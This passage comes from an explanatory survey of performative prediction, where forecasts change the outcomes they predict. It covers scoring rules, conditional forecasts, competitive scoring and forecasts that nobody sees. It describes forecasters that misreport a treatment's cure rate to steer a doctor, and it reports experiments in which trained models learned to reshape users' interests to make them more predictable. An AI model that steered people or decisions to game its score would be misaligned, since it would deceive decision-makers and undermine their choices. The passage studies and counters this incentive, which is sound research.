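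A different proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, but only when there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited. The rule would also have to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts when there are three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a similar two-outcome model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

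Another option is ordinary retraining, which would bring the shop's forecast to the stable value of 50%. When any of several forecasts would come true if issued, as with the bank, the forecast that retraining reaches depends on where it starts, not on which outcome is easiest to predict.

### A separate forecast for each action

If a forecast affects the outcome only through what a decision-maker does, the forecaster can give one forecast for each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a simplified epidemic as an example. If the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing and there are many. Any single forecast is therefore wrong. But the forecaster can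 correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions hold whatever the government decides.

The method requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action. If people also stay at home because the forecast frightens them, cases will fall even without distancing. The simplest version also requires that no unrecorded factor affect both the action and the outcome.

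Even when these conditions hold, the forecaster may score better by steering the decision. Boeken and colleagues give an example, retold here with two treatments. Treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B. The false forecast for A is then never scored, and the expected error falls to 0.19 because B's results are easier to predict.

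One fix is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The forecaster then has an incentive to get the doctor to choose A, but this requires the decision-maker to put a number on how good each outcome is. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small reward for accuracy can also make the forecast for the chosen action honest, if the decision-maker knows how much the actions differ in value.

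Their other repair removes the reward for easy predictions. Suppose n patients get the same treatment, a share s of them recover, and the forecast was f. The forecaster's penalty for that treatment is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second part subtracts the error that chance alone would cause, so on average the penalty depends only on how far the forecast was from the truth. In the shop example, a similar penalty would average 0 for the honest forecast and 0.04 for a forecast of 0 or 1. But the decision-maker would need several comparable shops with the same forecast, so the method can't score a one-off event. The forecaster also has no reason to be honest about a treatment that nobody gets, though it no longer gains by lying.

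A decision-maker could check every forecast by sometimes choosing each action at random. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action, even rarely. A decision-maker may also have little reason to use such a method. In the model in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), the decision rule that is best for the decision-maker removes the forecaster's incentive to be honest.

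### Competition between forecasters

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters for predictions and scoring each one by how much better it does than the average of the others. These scores always add up to zero. Making an event easier to predict would help all the forecasters equally, so none would gain an advantage from it.

Suppose two forecasters assess the two treatments, and the doctor believes the more favourable forecast for each. If both are honest, the doctor chooses A and neither forecaster has an advantage. If one says that A cures only 20% and the other is honest, the doctor still chooses A. The dishonest forecaster then has an expected error of 0.34 and the honest one 0.25, so the dishonest one loses by 0.09. If both say 20%, the doctor chooses B and they tie, but either could win by 0.09 by telling the truth about A.

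Hudson proves that under these rules the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning any situation where no forecaster can do better by changing its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that make the forecasters' scores add up to a constant can achieve this, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The decision-maker must also be willing to believe the more favourable forecast when two forecasts disagree, although Hudson shows that some other ways of combining forecasts work too. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a professor asks only which restaurant to choose for lunch, a forecaster can still influence what the professor orders, for example by predicting an unenjoyable meal so that the professor picks something cheap. Hudson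 shows that repeatedly splitting a long list of actions in half can identify the best one without asking about every pair.

### Forecasts that nobody sees

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an AI only on forecasts that nobody reads. Before each forecast reaches its readers, there is a small chance that the system hides it and sends it to an automatic scorer. The reward is

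R = I × S(outcome, forecast),

where S is a proper scoring rule and I is 1 if the forecast stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A published forecast earns nothing, so the AI can't gain by influencing its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the same point with a diagram of causes, in which what actually happens after people read the answer has no path to the reward.

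The drawback is that the AI learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A forecast affected profits only if people saw it, in which case the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. A published forecast for this company would have to be 10.5 to come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

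The method also works only for questions that someone can answer when the forecast is hidden. If doctors try a new treatment only after a favourable forecast, they won't try it when the forecast is hidden, so the scorer will have no result to use. The doctors also can't ask a second AI the same question, because the first AI might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer.

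In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the whole training process. They would train a predictor only on a fixed set of records and never use the effects of its published forecasts to train it or choose its successor. A separate check would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it was too likely to cause harm. Their safety argument is theoretical and assumes, among other things, that few of the predictors that training could produce would be dangerous.

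Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues that a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it describes the wrong world, since the person who asked always meant to read it. But if a forecast has to be accurate after people read it, several different forecasts may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if given, because the answer also influences investors who read it. A predictor that chose among them could favour the forecast that led to the most predictable world.

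Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule set in advance. Under certain conditions, the set is a range between the probability if no forecast is given and the forecast that repeated updating would reach. If the shop would have a 40% chance of closing without a forecast, and repeated updating would reach 50%, the reported range would be 40% to 50%. The simplest version of the rule can leave out some forecasts that would come true, so the founder might hear only about the low ones. Another version includes them all, but the resulting set may be too wide to be much use.

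### Whether trained systems exploit the incentive

A model might not exploit an incentive to steer people, even when doing so would improve its score. Ordinary training adjusts the model to fit each batch of data without accounting for how the model's earlier forecasts affected that data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether other training methods lead models to exploit the incentive.

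In the simplest test, a model forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round, which makes later forecasts easier. Models with ordinary training didn't learn to make this error, but many did with *population-based training*, which trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This favours models that have made their own data easier to predict.

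A second test used a program that was meant to maximize only its immediate reward but could give up some of it to earn more in the next round. Population-based training often led the program to do this too. *Q-learning*, a common form of reinforcement learning, had the same result in three of five runs, without any copying between models. The program tended to repeat its choices, so it gave up reward in the same rounds in which it received extra reward for having done so the round before, and it learned to associate the two.

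The researchers then simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the model predict clicks more accurately, but it also changed users' interests more and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Some change was inevitable in the simulation, but among models with more than 60% accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

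Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each model between copies of its environment, so that a different model would benefit from any change it caused. This greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work well on the news site.

Hudson later tested models that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. The training deliberately accounted for how each forecast affected the decision. Without competition, the models steered the decision-maker towards actions whose results were easy to predict. They became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also undid steering the model had already learned, and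 worked faster than removing the incentive. The experiment shows that competition can counter the incentive to steer, but because Hudson built that incentive into the training, it doesn't show how often models would learn to steer in ordinary training.

Some current forecasting models learn without a direct incentive to steer people. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains language models with proper scoring rules on questions about news events whose results are already known, so the forecasts can't change what happened. Hudson warns that a model trained on past events might still start to steer people once it can influence the events it forecasts. The incentive could also return if a company tests several versions of a model on live forecasts and keeps the most accurate. The company may then select one that makes people more predictable, much as population-based training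 did in the simulations.
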